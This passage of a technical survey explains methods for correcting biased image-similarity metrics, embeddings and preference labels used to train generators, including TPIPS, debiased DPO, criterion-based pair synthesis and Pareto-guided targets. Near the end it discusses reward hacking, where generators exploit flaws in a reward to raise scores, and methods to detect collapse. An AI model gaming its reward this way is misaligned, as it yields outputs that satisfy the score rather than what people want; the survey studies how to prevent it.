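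An image generator rendered the prompts, and GPT-5.2 revised the list of aspects to fit what the images showed. Five people then chose the odd one out for each aspect, or said they couldn't tell. The dataset contains about a million votes on 24,342 sets of images, including votes on overall similarity.

TPIPS scores pairs, so training has to convert its scores into a prediction about three images. The more similar two images are, the more likely the third is the odd one out:

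probability that image 3 is odd = exp(s₁₂/τ) / [exp(s₁₂/τ) + exp(s₁₃/τ) + exp(s₂₃/τ)]

Here s₁₂ is the similarity of images 1 and 2, and τ is a temperature, as in CLIP's training. If the three similarities are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 and τ is 0.1, image 3 has a probability of 84%. Training brings these probabilities closer to the shares of votes.

The researchers tried three ways of including the phrase, all based on the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B:

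- In late fusion, the model reads each image separately with the phrase and produces an embedding for that aspect. The score is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings.
- In mid fusion, the model also reads the images separately, but the score compares its internal activations at several layers, as LPIPS does. The phrase determines the weight of each channel.
- In early fusion, the model reads the phrase and both images together, so it can compare matching parts directly. It then produces one embedding per image, and the score is their cosine similarity.

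The table shows how often each measure agreed with a randomly chosen rater. The second test uses the outputs of 17 programs for tasks such as photo editing and 3D modelling. None of these programs supplied training images. For NIGHTS, DreamSim's own dataset, raters judged only overall similarity.

| Measure | Odd one out | Outputs of other programs | NIGHTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | 46.2 | 69.5 | 76.4 |
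| DreamSim | 50.5 | 72.9 | 96.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.4 | 70.7 | – |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B, untuned | 58.3 | 73.5 | 87.9 |
| TPIPS, late fusion | 64.1 | 77.9 | 94.0 |
| TPIPS, early fusion | 64.7 | 79.3 | – |
| Another person | 67.5 | about 89 | – |

The untuned Qwen model, unlike DreamSim, takes the phrase as input, so TPIPS's lead over the untuned model shows that the human votes improved the measure. On the outputs of other programs, TPIPS closed only part of the gap to human agreement. On renderings from new viewpoints, it only matched DreamSim, at 96.6%, probably because one rendering was usually much worse than the other.

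TPIPS does not always judge only the aspect it is given. When asked to compare the number of objects, it scored a pair of ducks as more similar to another pair of ducks than to pairs of other things. Vision-language models helped to choose the aspects, so the data may lack aspects that these models overlook. TPIPS also has about 30 times as many parameters as DreamSim, so running it as a reward takes much more compute. The researchers suggest using it to train generators but have not tested this.

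### Fitting a measure to particular people

*CLPIPS* (Trinh, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2026) adapted LPIPS to human rankings. Twenty participants each tried to reproduce ten target images, rewriting a prompt ten times for each, and then ranked the ten results by similarity to the target. The researchers trained LPIPS to give the higher-ranked image of each pair a smaller distance, changing only the weights that combine the network's layers.

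The adapted metric's rank correlation with the human rankings was 0.524, compared with 0.432 for ordinary LPIPS. The paper's title calls the metric personalized, but it uses one set of weights for all 20 people. Trinh and colleagues acknowledge that these weights capture only the group's average preferences and that they have not directly tested how well the weights transfer to unseen images. The improvement may therefore be smaller in new tasks.

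*Alignment of visual brain encoding models with individual perceptual similarity judgments* (2026) fits a metric to each person. Each participant judges the similarity of 100 images. Training then learns a personal weight for each of the 1,792 entries in DreamSim's embedding, while DreamSim's network stays fixed. The researchers use the weighted DreamSim to predict that person's judgements for about 9,000 images.

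Such weights can reverse a label. In the example from the beginning, the target was (2, 1, 2), and candidate B, (4, 0, 3), had a higher cosine similarity to it than candidate A, (2, 2, 1). If one person's weights double the second entry of each vector, A's similarity is 0.88 and B's is 0.81, so the label changes to A. The person doesn't have to explain what the second entry represents.

However, 1,792 weights learned from only 100 images could overfit those images. New weights also can't add information that the network doesn't represent. Learning only the channel weights in TPIPS, with its vision-language model frozen, gave 45.6% agreement on the odd-one-out test, compared with 63.8% when the model was also tuned.

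### Training embeddings to keep facts and ignore style

The altered copies and wordy rewrites can also serve as training data. In November 2026, Adeola used them to turn F2LLM-v2-80M into FOF-80M, an embedding model meant to respond to facts but not to style. The source texts were 83,689 passages from Wikipedia, scientific abstracts, short stories and reasoning exercises. Adeola instructed a language model to expand each passage to 1.5 to 5 times its length while keeping every fact, but about a quarter of the test rewrites were at least 6.7 times as long. The language model also made a near copy of each passage with one detail changed, such as a name, number or cause. In one story, it replaced the game Bubble Witch with Candy Crush.

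Training used a contrastive loss like CLIP's, which required the model to give the original a higher similarity to its rewrite than to the altered copy or to texts from other examples. The altered copy is the hardest alternative to rule out, so the model has to use a detail it could otherwise ignore.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite ranked above altered copy | 0.42% | 29.37% |
| Average similarity to the rewrite | 0.827 | 0.982 |
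| Average similarity to the altered copy | 0.992 | 0.950 |
| Similarity between versions in different styles (DiSC) | 0.791 | 0.956 |
| Finding other versions of the same text (DiSC) | 98.8% | 88.4% |
| Telling implication from contradiction (SNLI) | 87.5% | 70.4% |
| Correlation with ratings of summaries' factual consistency | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Correlation with ratings of summaries' relevance | 0.41 | 0.12 |

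After training, the rewrites had a higher average similarity than the altered copies, yet the altered copy still scored higher in about 71% of cases. This can happen if the rewrite leads by a wide margin in a minority of cases. For example, if the rewrite scores 0.02 lower in seven cases and 0.16 higher in three, its average is 0.034 higher. FOF-80M would therefore still give the wrong preference label in most cases on this test.

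The losses on ordinary tasks come from the training data. Every rewrite kept all the facts, so the model learned to treat a missing fact as a difference, though a good summary leaves out most of the article. One summary of a football story received the highest rating for factual consistency, but its similarity fell from 0.91 to 0.45 after training. The model can also score a summary too high because its names match. Similarity rose from 0.41 to 0.89 for a summary that combined real Liverpool players with false claims about drug use.

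The model may have used the length of the rewrites as a shortcut. Longer test rewrites did not have a larger lead, which is evidence against a simple preference for long texts. But nearly all the rewrites were longer than the altered copies and written in a generated style, so the model could have learned to recognize that style. Adeola notes that length-matched examples would be a better test.

### Correcting labels with a human sample

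A developer can also keep the biased labeller and use some human labels to correct its effect on training. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *DeDPO*, did this for image generators. They had 5,000 pairs of images, of which 1,250 kept their human labels. A vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, labelled the rest. The method also needs Qwen's labels for the 1,250 pairs, because it learns from the difference:

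loss = (average over all pairs, with AI labels) + (average over human-labelled pairs, with human labels) − (average over human-labelled pairs, with AI labels)

The last two terms estimate how much the loss changes when human labels replace the AI's. If the AI's labels are always right, these terms cancel, and the model learns from all 5,000 pairs. If the AI is biased, the terms remove the bias on average.

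The same loss results from adjusting the label of each human-labelled pair:

adjusted label = AI label + (all pairs / human-labelled pairs) × (human label − AI label)

In this experiment, the ratio is 5,000/1,250, or 4. Suppose people would prefer image A (label 1) in each of four similar pairs, but the AI always picks image B (label 0). A person has labelled one of the four pairs, so that pair's adjusted label is 0 + 4 × (1 − 0), or 4.

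Each pair pushes the model in proportion to the pair's label minus the model's current probability for A. If that probability is 0.5, the three uncorrected pairs each contribute −0.5 and the corrected one contributes 3.5. The total is 2.0, the same as four correct labels would contribute, so the one human label makes up for the AI making the same error on the other three pairs.

This works only if the human-labelled pairs represent the rest, for example because the developer chose them randomly. The AI labeller must also not have learned from the same human labels. Otherwise, it would seem more accurate on those pairs than it is on the rest, and the correction would be too small. The loss is unbiased only on average, so a small human sample can still make the correction noisy. Pham and colleagues prove that the labeller can be fairly inaccurate without slowing learning much, but the proof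 needs further assumptions about the models' smoothness and complexity.

The table gives the average PickScore of images from two generators, each trained with different labels.

| Labels and method | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| 1,250 human, DPO | 21.76 | 22.57 |
| 5,000 human, DPO | 21.88 | 22.84 |
| 1,250 human + 3,750 Qwen, DPO | 21.71 | 22.61 |
| 1,250 human + 3,750 Qwen, debiased DPO | 21.91 | 22.83 |
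| 1,250 human + 3,750 CLIP, DPO | 21.46 | 22.50 |
| 1,250 human + 3,750 CLIP, debiased DPO | 21.90 | 22.57 |

With the correction, using a quarter of the human labels gave about the same result as using all of them. Adding AI labels without the correction lowered the PickScore of Stable Diffusion 1.5. The differences were much smaller on a second dataset, where ordinary DPO did slightly better in two of six comparisons.

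Qwen's labels matched people's choices in about 80% of a held-out sample, while CLIP's matched in about 50%, no better than guessing. CLIP's labels should therefore add almost nothing. With them, the corrected result for SDXL is the same as with the human labels alone, but for Stable Diffusion 1.5 it is 0.14 higher. Some of the method's benefit may therefore come from something other than better labels, such as the adjusted labels' stronger effect on training.

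No people compared the final images. In comparisons judged by Gemini 2.5 Flash, images from debiased DPO won about 57% of the time, and images from DPO with 5,000 human labels won 27–31%. The other evidence comes from PickScore, HPSv2 and an aesthetic score, which may share biases with the human training labels.

The correction also moves the labels towards people's biases. Pham and colleagues found that Qwen tended to choose the image that matched the artistic style in the prompt, while people often chose the more photorealistic image even when the prompt asked for a painting. If the label is meant to show which image follows the prompt better, replacing Qwen's choice with the human one can make the label worse.

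### Building pairs around one criterion

A preference label doesn't show why one answer won. If the preferred answer cites better sources but is also longer, a model may learn to write longer answers. In *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) start from a criterion, such as citing primary sources, and construct pairs to teach it. A language model writes questions for which the criterion may matter, and several models produce 20 answers to each question. Two judges score every answer from 1 to 10. One judge scores how well it meets the criterion, and the other scores its overall quality without seeing the criterion.

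The activation test then checks whether the criterion matters for a question. It compares the overall scores of answers that meet the criterion with those of answers that don't:

d = (average of answers that meet it − average of answers that don't) / standard deviation within the groups

If the first group scores 7, 8 and 9 and the second scores 6, 7 and 8, the averages differ by 1 and the standard deviation within each group is 1, so d is 1. The method keeps questions with a d between 0.5 and 2. A d below 0.5 means the criterion hardly affects quality or other differences hide its effect. A d above 2 may mean the bad answers are obviously bad, or scores vary too little within each group for a reliable estimate.

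A second check, the attribution ratio, applies to each pair of answers:

attribution ratio = criterion gap / the larger of the criterion gap and the overall gap

Each gap is the difference between the two answers' scores from one judge. If the criterion gap is 2 and the overall gap is 5, the ratio is 0.4, and the method discards the pair because the ratio must be at least 0.6. One medical example is a question about which drug lowers triglycerides without risking muscle damage. The correct answer leads by 8 points on the criterion and 2 points overall, so the ratio is 1.

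A ratio of 1 does not prove that the criterion caused the whole difference in quality. In another example, the criterion is variety in ways to say "thank you for your help". The preferred answer leads by 4 points on the criterion and 1 point overall, but it also has about twice as many phrases as the other. The ratio does not show whether the overall judge rewarded variety or length. Both judges are also the same model with different instructions, so they may share biases.

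On IFBench, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, Qwen3-8B scored 25.7% before training. It reached 32.3% after DPO on 35,000 human-labelled pairs and 35.0% after DPO on 20,000 criterion-based pairs. Removing the attribution ratio lowered the 35.0% score to 31.3%, and also removing the activation test lowered it to 28.7%. This suggests that both checks help, but each result comes from a single training run.

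The method can work without human preference labels. For legal questions, Wang and colleagues took the criteria directly from Chinese statutes, and the same model's score on a legal benchmark rose from 41.3 to 47.9. But the criteria for the IFBench experiment came from the human-labelled pairs. The method also discards most of what it generates. The medical version made 5.4 million calls to the judges and cost an estimated $1,600–1,900 for about 2,000 pairs.

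### Setting a different target for each prompt

*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport* attributes some reward hacking to the fact that prompts differ in how high their images can score. Its authors generated 50 images for each of 20 prompts, and the range of ICT scores varied from prompt to prompt. A plain wall, for instance, may never score as high on beauty as a sunset. Many training methods ignore this and use one target C for all prompts:

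loss = C − weighted sum of the rewards

When an image is already about as good as its prompt allows, this loss still rewards a higher score, and exploiting a flaw in the reward may be the only way to get one. The problem is that the pressure to raise the score never stops. The value of C can't be the cause, because adding a constant to a loss doesn't change how the model learns.

Before training, the generator makes 50 images for each prompt, and the proposed method uses those on the Pareto frontier as targets. An image is on the frontier if no other image is at least as good on every reward and better on at least one. If three images score (0.8, 0.5), (0.6, 0.7) and (0.5, 0.4) on two rewards, the first two are on the frontier. Optimal transport then matches the generator's new images to these targets, minimizing the total squared distance between their scores. Training reduces this distance,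 so the signal weakens as an image's scores approach its target's.

The method starts with four rewards. On two collections of human choices, CLIP predicted the preferred image 60.3% of the time, HPS 72.9%, ICT 87.6% and HP 88.5%. GPT-4o regularly inspects the generated images for early signs of collapse. When it finds them, it removes the responsible reward and returns training to an earlier version of the generator. Once only ICT and HP remain, the method uses new images that score higher than others on both rewards as training targets, so the generator can improve beyond its original frontier.

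The table compares images from several trained generators with images from the original. The last column shows how often people preferred the full method's images to those of the generator in that row.

| Training | Better on ICT and HP | Better on all four | Worse on all four | Full method preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HP only | 36.2% | 13.7% | 4.1% | 61.3% |
| Weighted sum, one target | 28.3% | 13.4% | 2.6% | 79.6% |
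| Weighted sum, target for each prompt | 29.8% | 13.7% | 3.5% | 73.1% |
| Full method | 48.0% | 17.1% | 2.4% | – |

People also preferred the full method's images to the original generator's in 76.3% of cases, so the method improved more than the reward scores. But giving each prompt its own target barely improved on the weighted sum, so most of the full method's advantage must come from its other parts, such as removing the weaker rewards, matching images to the frontier and updating the targets. Training on HP alone was the strongest competitor, which suggests that choosing a good reward matters a lot.

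### Choosing a correction

The approaches differ in what a developer has to know and collect beforehand.

| Approach | Must the unwanted attribute be known? | Human data | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-prompted metric (TPIPS) | No, but the developer must name what to compare | About a million votes, already collected | A large model for every comparison |
| DreamSim weighted for one person | No | That person's judgements of 100 images | Collecting the judgements |
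| Fact-sensitive embedding (FOF-80M) | Yes | None | Generating 83,000 triplets and 20–30 hours on one GPU |
| Debiased DPO | No | 1,250 labelled pairs in the experiments | Collecting a representative sample |
| Criterion-based pairs | No, but the developer must name the wanted quality | None if written criteria exist | Nearly a dollar per medical pair |
| Pareto targets | No, but GPT-4o needs examples of collapse | None beyond the data behind the rewards | 50 images per prompt, about 12% of training time |

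The artifact reward, the attractiveness correction and rewards for a segmented subject also require a developer to know what is wrong. Pairwise comparison and the correction for metric interference do not require this. However, pairwise comparison can preserve a judge's bias, and the correction for metric interference relies on scores that may be inflated.

If the developer knows the attribute and can describe the right comparison, a text-prompted metric is the simplest option for images, budget permitting. If the fault is unknown, debiased DPO is more suitable, because the human-labeled sample can correct errors that nobody has identified. The people labeling that sample should judge what the score is meant to measure, not just choose the image they like.

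A correction can introduce a new bias, so the developer should repeat the test on the corrected measure and include attributes that were not a problem before. For example, FOF-80M would do better than its starting model on a test of style, but worse on a test of whether it accepts faithful summaries that leave out minor details.
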